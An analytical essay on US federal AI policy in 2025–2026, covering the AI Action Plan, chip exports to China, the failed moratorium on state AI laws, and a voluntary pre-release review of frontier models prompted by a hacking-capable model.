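Kratsios also criticized the tests themselves. He said that biologists check whether a model could help someone make a weapon by sitting down and asking it questions, and that nobody knows how to turn that into a standard measurement. He wanted CAISI to work on "the measurement science of models". Members of the House Science Committee had made similar complaints in 2023, so scientific criticism may have shaped the center's new job. But CAISI belongs to a measurement agency, and Kratsios used the criticism to justify more research on testing.

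Safety advocates had feared a much worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, liked parts of it but called it a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so its approval is hard to attribute to sympathy with the White House. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also praised the plan.

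The government mainly gave up compulsion. Trump had already canceled the rule that made developers report their tests, and the plan did not replace it. Companies could ignore the new "evaluations ecosystem," and nobody knew how much money the research would get. This was a real loss for people worried about catastrophe, but a much smaller change than Sacks's attacks on "doomers" suggested, since the government was proposing to study many of the dangers that doomers talk about.

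### DeepSeek's model and the race

The plan's full title is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and its first sentence says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Ball told Statecraft that Trump's whole objective for the document was "Achieve American AI dominance".

DeepSeek had just made the race look closer by releasing its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors worried that developers would need fewer of its chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, quotes Sacks as saying that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

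R1 can't have caused the revocation, which Trump had promised more than 13 months earlier. R1 also came too late to explain why Trump's team decided during the transition to write a plan. But it arrived before the drafting, and probably made support for open-weight models more urgent, since R1 was one.

LeCun rejected the lesson that Sacks drew from DeepSeek. He wrote that week that people who thought China was overtaking the United States were misreading the event, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. He noted that DeepSeek had built on published research, including work from Meta. The White House encouraged open models, as LeCun would have wanted, but it did so as part of the race with China, and he thought a contest between nations was the wrong way to understand DeepSeek's success.

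Some of the concern about China was clearly sincere, and it explains the plan's support for AI exports well. Kratsios told CSIS that in Trump's first term he spent far too much of his time asking foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. They often refused because the United States couldn't offer a convenient package to replace it. He did not want that to happen again with AI, so the plan helps American companies sell chips, models and software abroad together. He formed this view before ChatGPT existed and before a16z began its campaign on AI, so he probably didn't get it from AI lobbyists.

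Competition with China explains the retreat from safety less well, because Biden's officials were also preoccupied with China. In October 2022 they restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Some of his officials believed that AI as capable as people might come soon and give whichever country built it first a lasting advantage. The administration tried to slow China down while also making American developers report their safety tests. Fear of China therefore coexisted with an emphasis on safety for more than two years, so something else must explain why officials started to treat the two as opposites.

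Part of the answer may be a different view of how fast AI would improve. Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That judgment looks hasty after the advances of 2026. If no country is about to build such a system, it matters less whether China gets the chips to train one, and more whether other countries use American technology. Sacks described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Ball said "adoption" was a theme in every item of the plan.

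The skeptical scientists may have contributed to this change. LeCun's doubts about language models fit it well, and so does Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on slow adoption. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding had popularized the argument about adoption in the rivalry with China, and Ball's interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution mentioned Ding when they discussed it. Chipmakers also had billions of dollars at stake in a strategy of selling abroad. And someone can believe that powerful AI is decades away without believing that it would be safe.

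### Selling chips to the rival

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. It reversed the decision about a week before the plan came out. Kratsios assured CSIS that each sale would need a license and that the best chips would stay off limits. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% share.

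Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said the H20 decision threatened American dominance, "all in favor of one chipmaker’s near-term profits". The administration argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Ball thought this was a legitimate argument, but he told Statecraft that it needed numbers. He said the government should decide how much better an exported chip could be than China's best, and how many Nvidia could sell. The supply of advanced chips is limited, so selling them to China leaves fewer for American companies.

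Licensing each sale separately is a weak way to carry out a strategy that depends on keeping the balance right. The plan recommends that officials explore having chips report their location, to catch smugglers, but does not specify which chips China may legally buy. The sales show that concern about the race did not by itself decide policy when a large American company wanted something that might help China compete, though they do not prove that officials were insincere about China. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be "the most dovish president on China" the country would have for some time.

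In *Scaling Laws*, Ball attributed the repeated appeals to China to divisions on the right, where libertarians who want few rules share a party with people who distrust large technology companies and worry about what chatbots do to children. He said that in the long term politicians would have to do better than "China, China, China", which they said because "we can't agree on anything else". He compared it to "shipping the org chart", a software expression for a product that reflects the internal divisions of the company that made it. He added that Democrats had done the same.

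Ball thought the rivalry was real and had helped write a plan to win it. But when everyone accepts an argument, people can use it to support almost any policy. OpenAI named China more than 30 times in its submission, including as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Anthropic cites the danger from China to argue for stricter limits on chips, while Nvidia cites it to argue for selling more of them.

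## The campaign to block state AI laws

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas used the rivalry with China to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2025 he told fellow Republicans that voting against it would be "a massive gift to communist China", according to The Daily BS's *Ted Cruz fears GOP senators attempt to scrap provision in Trump's megabill* (2025). Days later the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, and in December Trump pursued the same aim by executive order. Large technology companies badly wanted the moratorium and are legally required to disclose much of their political spending, so their influence is easier to study on this issue than in Trump's other AI decisions.

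### What the moratorium would have done

House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Their text would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). States could still have enforced laws that didn't single out AI, such as those against fraud. The bill contained no federal rule to replace the state laws, although preemption usually comes with one.

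A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, but the Byrd rule requires every provision to concern the budget directly. House Republicans therefore attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte argued that a thousand state bills would interfere with spending that money. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present", according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

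Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd rule. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that under his version, a state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it did not regulate AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought a loophole put all $42 billion of the states' broadband money at risk. If she was right, few states could have afforded to refuse. Cruz's committee said the program was optional.

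### Where Cruz got the idea

The proposal came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. In May 2024 he called for a "learning period" moratorium on AI rules, citing as precedent a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. He recommended the moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following month (Thierer 2024). A year later Cruz asked Sam Altman and three other technology executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period", citing the same law. The phrase is unusual enough that its reuse is good evidence Cruz got the idea from Thierer. The precedent is weaker than Cruz made it sound, because the 1998 law limited taxes and left states free to regulate what companies did online.

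Thierer had listened to Ng and LeCun. In April 2023, while many researchers were calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the two held an online discussion about why they opposed a pause. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) called the discussion "worth watching" and stressed their point that governments should address particular applications without stopping the underlying technology.

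Documented links therefore connect two skeptical scientists to Thierer, who proposed the moratorium, and Thierer to Cruz. These links are only weak evidence that the scientists influenced the proposal. Thierer had published his book on "permissionless innovation" nine years before that discussion, and he would very likely have proposed the moratorium without it. When he testified to the House Judiciary Committee after the moratorium's defeat, his footnotes cited a16z's lawyers and lobbyists and several writers on constitutional law, among others.

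### What the companies spent

The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it from the White House. Bellan (2025) reported in *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* that Altman, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, also favored it. The US Chamber of Commerce published a letter of support on behalf of hundreds of businesses.

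OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles disclosure filings, counted 648 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. The figures below come from lobbying and election filings, the groups' announcements and press reports.

| Who | Amount | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
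| Meta | $24.4 million | 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| a16z | About $1.8 million | 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Nvidia | $640,000 | 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Elon Musk | More than $250 million | 2024 election | Trump and other Republicans |
| Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | At least $2.5 million each | 2024 election | A committee supporting Trump |
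| Leading the Future, backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised | 2025 | Candidates in the 2026 midterms who favor light regulation |
| Meta | $65 million planned | 2026 | State elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million | February 2026 | Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards |

Lobbyists must report which subjects they worked on but not how much they spent on each, so Meta's total also covers privacy, antitrust and children's safety. OpenSecrets' 648 organizations include some that wanted stricter rules. Spending totals also leave out some of the most valuable access, which costs nothing. For a company of its size, Nvidia spent little on lobbying, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could talk to Trump in person about selling chips to China.

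Donations are even harder to interpret, because people give to politicians who already agree with them. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, supported Cruz in his 2012 Senate race. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets told Government Technology that Thiel's agenda was "not strictly motivated by financial or business concerns" and that he wanted to elect people who thought like him. Such donations can help elect a sympathetic senator without changing anyone's mind. Musk, by far the biggest donor, had supported SB 1047, so it makes little sense to treat his millions as payment for ignoring catastrophic risk.

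The political committees formed for the midterms could not have caused the push for the moratorium, because Leading the Future was announced in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Targeting him may well have made other legislators nervous about writing similar bills.

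The outcome is the best evidence of how much influence the companies had. Lobbying probably helps explain why the moratorium got into the budget bill, since few voters were asking for it. But the moratorium failed in the Senate, even though the companies had the support of a chairman in each chamber and two senior White House officials, and Republicans were desperate to pass the bill.

### Companies that wanted something else

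Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* on June 5 that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that in ten years "all bets are off" (Edwards 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). He wanted a federal standard requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers.

Some investors were lukewarm about the campaign. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, told a House hearing on May 21 that he preferred one national framework to 50 state ones. But he said that having no guardrails could do "real societal harm", and he favored simple disclosure requirements for developers. Obernolte described him as "supportive, but with some caveats", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*.

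At the same hearing, Obernolte denied that the moratorium was a gift to large companies. He said they had the lawyers to handle a thousand different state laws, and that he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage". Compliance costs do fall harder on small firms, but Microsoft and Meta would hardly have made the moratorium their top priority if they had expected it to help only their smaller rivals.

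### The Republicans who refused

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, enough for Cruz to keep the moratorium in the bill on a party-line vote. But by late June, The Texas Tribune listed four Republicans among his firmest opponents: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Rand Paul of Kentucky. With all 47 Democrats, they made up the 51 votes needed to remove it.

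Their reasons differed. Paul told Privacy Daily (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025) that he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do". Hawley, a longtime critic of large technology companies, promised to get the provision removed when he appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Blackburn worried about children and Tennessee's musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. The state's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the moratorium's "broad definitions" endangered the act, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025).

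Republicans outside Washington objected too. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, opposed the measure, and Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* lists 40 attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and several evangelical groups among the opponents. In Texas, Cruz's state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed an AI law that would probably have cost the state its share of the new fund, which concerned Senator John Cornyn, the other Texas Republican.

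Cruz tried to make the issue partisan again. He said any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium should buy a T-shirt announcing support for the "DEI speech police". PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, a clip from an Axios event, shows him warning against letting Gavin Newsom and Karen Bass, the Democratic mayor of Los Angeles, set the rules.

The moratorium nearly passed after a compromise. Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and people's likenesses. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn withdrew her support within a day, telling the Senate that Congress had proved unable to legislate on new technology while the states had done so. She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment that killed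 the moratorium.

The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look bigger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and so did nearly everyone who had supported him. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) records that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. A vote held before the deal collapsed might have been close. Even so, Republicans could not hold together on AI as they did on taxes and Medicaid. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 the same day, with Vance breaking the tie.

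Opinion polls help explain why. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Pew Research Center also found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither question was about who should make the rules, so a respondent could have wanted strict federal regulation and no state laws. But Republican senators had little reason to think voters would punish them for voting against Cruz.

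Some of the opposition did concern advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned ads on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that Cruz and other Republicans had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". Greene wrote after the vote that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). She was probably half joking, but she had also warned in June that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. LeCun and Ng had not made that worry disreputable among Republicans like her.

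### The December order

Republican leaders tried again in November to pass a moratorium, this time as part of the annual defense bill. State attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter citing scams, "delusional" chatbot answers and inappropriate conversations with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

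Trump signed his order on December 11. A president can't cancel a state law, so he relied on lawsuits, federal funding and federal agencies. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gives the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on that list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money, as far as the law allows, and agencies would look for other grants they could withhold.

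In the order, Trump also asked two regulators to find grounds for overriding state laws. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The second request depends on Sacks's claim, made on podcasts that fall, that rules against discrimination force AI systems to lie. He gave Sacks, as his special adviser on AI, a role in nearly every step and asked him and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress.

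That draft law was not to override state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own purchases of AI. Blackburn and the attorneys general had complained most about children, so the child safety exception looks like an attempt to win them over. The order's defenders could also say that it answered a fair criticism of the moratorium by at least promising a national standard to replace the state laws. But it ordered the lawsuits to begin before anyone had written that standard.

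The order gave industry much of what it wanted. But the firms had asked Congress to halt enforcement, and a threat of litigation protects them much less, because a company must still obey a state's law until a court blocks it. Republicans were no more united than they had been in July. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, noted "creeping polarization" on AI regulation but pointed out that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wanted to regulate AI himself.

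### What the scientists contributed

Among the skeptical scientists, Ng most clearly supported the moratorium, but his letter regretting its defeat is dated July 9, eight days after the Senate vote. In it, he hoped that efforts to hold off "stifling regulations" would continue. The letter came five months before the December order, but Cruz, Sacks and the companies were already determined to try again when he wrote it.

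Ng's reasoning was also narrower than theirs. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, he attacked state bills that regulate models, such as the RAISE Act, and praised Texas for scaling back its bill to cover specific applications. The House moratorium would also have stopped Texas from enforcing that law's rules on AI. The only state law Trump named in his order was Colorado's, which covers AI used in important decisions such as hiring. Ng prefers rules on applications like these in principle, though he may not like Colorado's.

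At the May 21 hearing, supporters of the moratorium cited Vance's Paris speech, a *Wall Street Journal* article about Europe's weak technology industry, and Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI law and then backed a federal moratorium. Nobody mentioned the skeptical scientists LeCun, Ng or Li. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a sampling of endorsements later published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, quotes retailers, manufacturers, chambers of commerce and the anti-tax Club for Growth, but no AI scientist. A Turing Award winner would have strengthened that list, so the absence is some evidence that the sponsors weren't relying on scientific authority.

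The scientists' objections did reach the hearing indirectly. Thierer reminded the committee that Newsom had vetoed "a major AI regulatory effort" after many Democrats in Congress urged him to. Those Democrats had taken some of their material from Li's article. In May 2025, Thierer presented the veto as a sign that Democrats understood the danger of overregulation, which was more useful to a Republican committee than a professor's opinion.

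The risk of an AI catastrophe hardly came up at the hearing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, the only witness who opposed the moratorium, talked about a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, scammers who use cloned voices to swindle grandparents, and software that wrongly accused 40,000 people in Michigan of fraud. Blackburn opposed the moratorium for similar reasons. Li, Narayanan and Kapoor had been telling politicians for years to pay more attention to the harm AI was already doing, and that harm was the main argument against the moratorium in the Senate.

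## The 2026 plan to review models before release

Five months after Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, his officials drafted a plan for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before companies released them. Trump canceled the signing of the plan on May 21, 2026, signed a slightly weaker order on June 2, and in September dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Federal policy moved toward safety oversight and then partway back within a few months under the same president, so this episode can show which suspected causes of the 2025 turn changed along with policy.

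### Alarm over Mythos

Sacks left his White House post in late March, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, and could still call Trump directly.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in their own software. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The administration was now trying to limit who could use a company's model, although it had earlier abolished Biden's mandatory test reports.

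On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that officials were considering a review of new models before release. They wanted to avoid political blame if someone used AI for a devastating cyberattack, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026). They also wanted to know whether the models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some officials proposed giving the government first access to new models but not the power to block their release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that one option was to put the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge.

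Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action because he feared what Mythos could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and compared the plan to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Wiles rebuked him publicly, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

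Anthropic also had access to the administration. Görgen (2026) reported in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Wiles had met Dario Amodei and that the company's quarterly lobbying spending had risen from $360,000 to $1.6 million in a year. The higher figure was still about 25% of Meta's average quarterly spending in 2024. Bessent and Wiles probably took more notice of what Mythos could do than of Anthropic's lobbyists.

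Trump also faced pressure from the right. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to require tests of powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favored government safety tests and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had an interest in the result, but other polls had also found Republicans worried about AI.

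Sacks argued on Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should harden American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. He accepted that the danger was real but disputed the remedy.

### The canceled signing

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

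Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly indicated at official briefings that week that he wouldn't oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary review could slow releases and become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could make it mandatory. Semafor reported that the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to sympathetic officials on Vance's staff and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs.

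Trump told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The word "doomers" didn't fit the order's main supporters in government, who included the treasury secretary and officials worried about national security.

The draft was also milder than Trump's remark suggested. Developers could choose to give the government access to an advanced model for up to 90 days before release, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this was about as modest as a federal response could be. Frazier was not a neutral judge, since he had proposed something similar with Dean Ball, the main drafter of the 2025 Action Plan. But he and Rozenshtein acknowledged that 90 days is a real burden when companies release models so quickly, noting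 that six had come out in one three-month period. Sacks's worry about a later administration was reasonable too, because a new president can revoke an executive order along with its assurances, as Trump had shown in 2025.

The companies' positions are harder to reconcile with the argument about China. OpenAI and Anthropic had two of the most capable models and would have been among the first to face a delay, yet both supported the order. Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing AI developers, reportedly helped to stop it. Musk has long believed that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but that belief evidently didn't lead him to support this review, whatever he told Trump.

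### What Trump signed in June

The order Trump signed 12 days later, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

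| | Biden's AI order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Those with advanced hacking ability, as judged by the NSA | Same as the draft |
| Dangers named in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Must report on training and red-team tests | May give the government access for up to 90 days | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
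| Mandatory licensing | None | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. A company that took part fully could therefore wait more than a month before that public release.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with winning the shorter period and keeping the review voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. According to its source, he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for the clause against licensing. But the leaked May draft already included that clause and the voluntary terms, so if Sacks won those two concessions, he did so before Trump canceled the signing.

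Sacks's last-minute intervention changed little except the length of the review. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found that the only other notable difference was that the commerce secretary would now be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". BGR is a lobbying firm, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) also found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

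*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) attributes the weakening to warnings from Sacks and industry leaders that three months was an eternity in AI and could slow American companies while China raced ahead. This is good evidence that lobbying and the argument about China mattered, since the change matched the complaint. But the same people making the same argument couldn't stop the order, so lobbying and the China argument can explain only part of the outcome.

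The government soon went much further with Anthropic. In mid-June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, which led it to take down Mythos and a related model, Fable, that it had just released to the public. Amazon had raised safety concerns with Bessent. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime. Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule one out. Its licensing clause states only that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, and Lutnick used a different power.

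He lifted the controls on June 30. He said that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity. AEI, a free-market think tank, said that the Commerce Department had "strong-armed" the company. He had earlier taken "safety" out of the AI institute's name and complained about regulation disguised as national security, but he took the strictest federal action against an AI developer that year.

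### The "hoax" and what continued

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, called for a pause to keep superhuman AI from escaping control. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then said development should slow down. On *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the presenters spent much of an episode describing the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump. Trump told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

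The timing is consistent with Trump having picked up the idea from Sacks and his friends. But Trump had used the word "hoax" for years about climate change and other subjects, and he had an election coming and an AI boom to defend. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that on September 16 Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Even if the resignation was planned for publicity, that wouldn't show that Coxon was wrong about the danger.

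Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. On September 29, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary 308-word safety agreement, which he called "almost a constitution". *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agreement asks the leading developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the reporter that this was "no substitute for hard law".

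Yet the government kept reviewing models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October it had used the voluntary process on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent and Wiles still encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow developers or reduce competition. Trump gave a new task force 120 days to recommend a policy and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. As in 2025, some officials talked as if the danger were imaginary while others tested models for part of it.

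On May 5, CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the details from its website within days. By then it had reportedly carried out 40 evaluations of models before their release. The June order nevertheless let the NSA decide which models to cover, partly because CAISI's staff may not have access to classified information about threats. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted CAISI to do the job instead, even though Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

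In July CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation after three months in the job (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*).

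"Super Intelligence" had become the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't prove that anyone expected machines to outthink people. But it would be an odd choice for a government guided by LeCun, who said in June that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

### What the skeptics said meanwhile

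LeCun, a Turing Award winner, dismissed the alarm about Mythos almost immediately. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote on April 9, in a post reproduced by NewsX. If officials had relied on his judgment, they would have had little reason to draft a review plan in April or May. They drafted one anyway, so his public dissent was not enough to reassure them in this case.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't call for the plan either. In May they published an essay on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention in response to new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They thought it important to improve ordinary policymaking, including on misuse. This fit their earlier preference for resilience over limits on who may have powerful AI.

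Ng changed his position a little. In the week of the June order, he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that Mythos was a significant step forward in finding flaws in code and that attackers might exploit those flaws before defenders could fix them, which he called a "legitimate risk". He thought the order was a "close call" but a reasonable compromise. He still regarded human extinction as science fiction and complained that lobbyists had invoked it to seek burdensome rules.

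This concession can't have started the review, which officials had been planning for weeks. Ng had also warned in earlier letters against a more burdensome order, so he could in principle have helped to soften it. But he thanked only Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, for that work, and did not claim that anyone had consulted him. After the veto of SB 1047, he had thanked scientists as well as investors. The reports by Axios, Kahn and Semafor on who influenced the order don't mention LeCun, Ng, Li, Narayanan or Kapoor.

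The scientists objected to the June restrictions on Anthropic. LeCun compared the ban on foreigners using Mythos and Fable to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. In The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, Ng criticized both the government and Anthropic for using their power to restrict access. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted his terms, and nothing he said about the settlement suggests that the scientists persuaded him.

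The skeptics' central opinion, that extinction is implausible or at least speculative, stayed the same from April to October, so it can't explain why officials moved toward oversight in May or why Trump mocked the danger in September. Fear of China alone is also a weak explanation, since officials were worried about China throughout. So is partisanship alone, because Republicans were in power the whole time and some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted more oversight than his staff did.

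Mythos gave officials a new, concrete danger, and the people with the most influence over Trump's decision changed from week to week. Bessent and his allies got the order written while Sacks was out of the White House, and Sacks got it delayed as soon as he reached Trump. Evidence of danger and personal access to Trump explain the episode better than scientific opinion does.

The review is an imperfect test, however, because it was about hacking, and a person can fear hackers while agreeing with LeCun about extinction. Trump's definition of a dangerous model left out the ability to evade human control, which Biden's had included. The skeptics may have helped make that omission acceptable. It also has a simpler explanation, which is that Mythos's skill at hacking had frightened officials, and they gave the review to agencies that deal with hackers.

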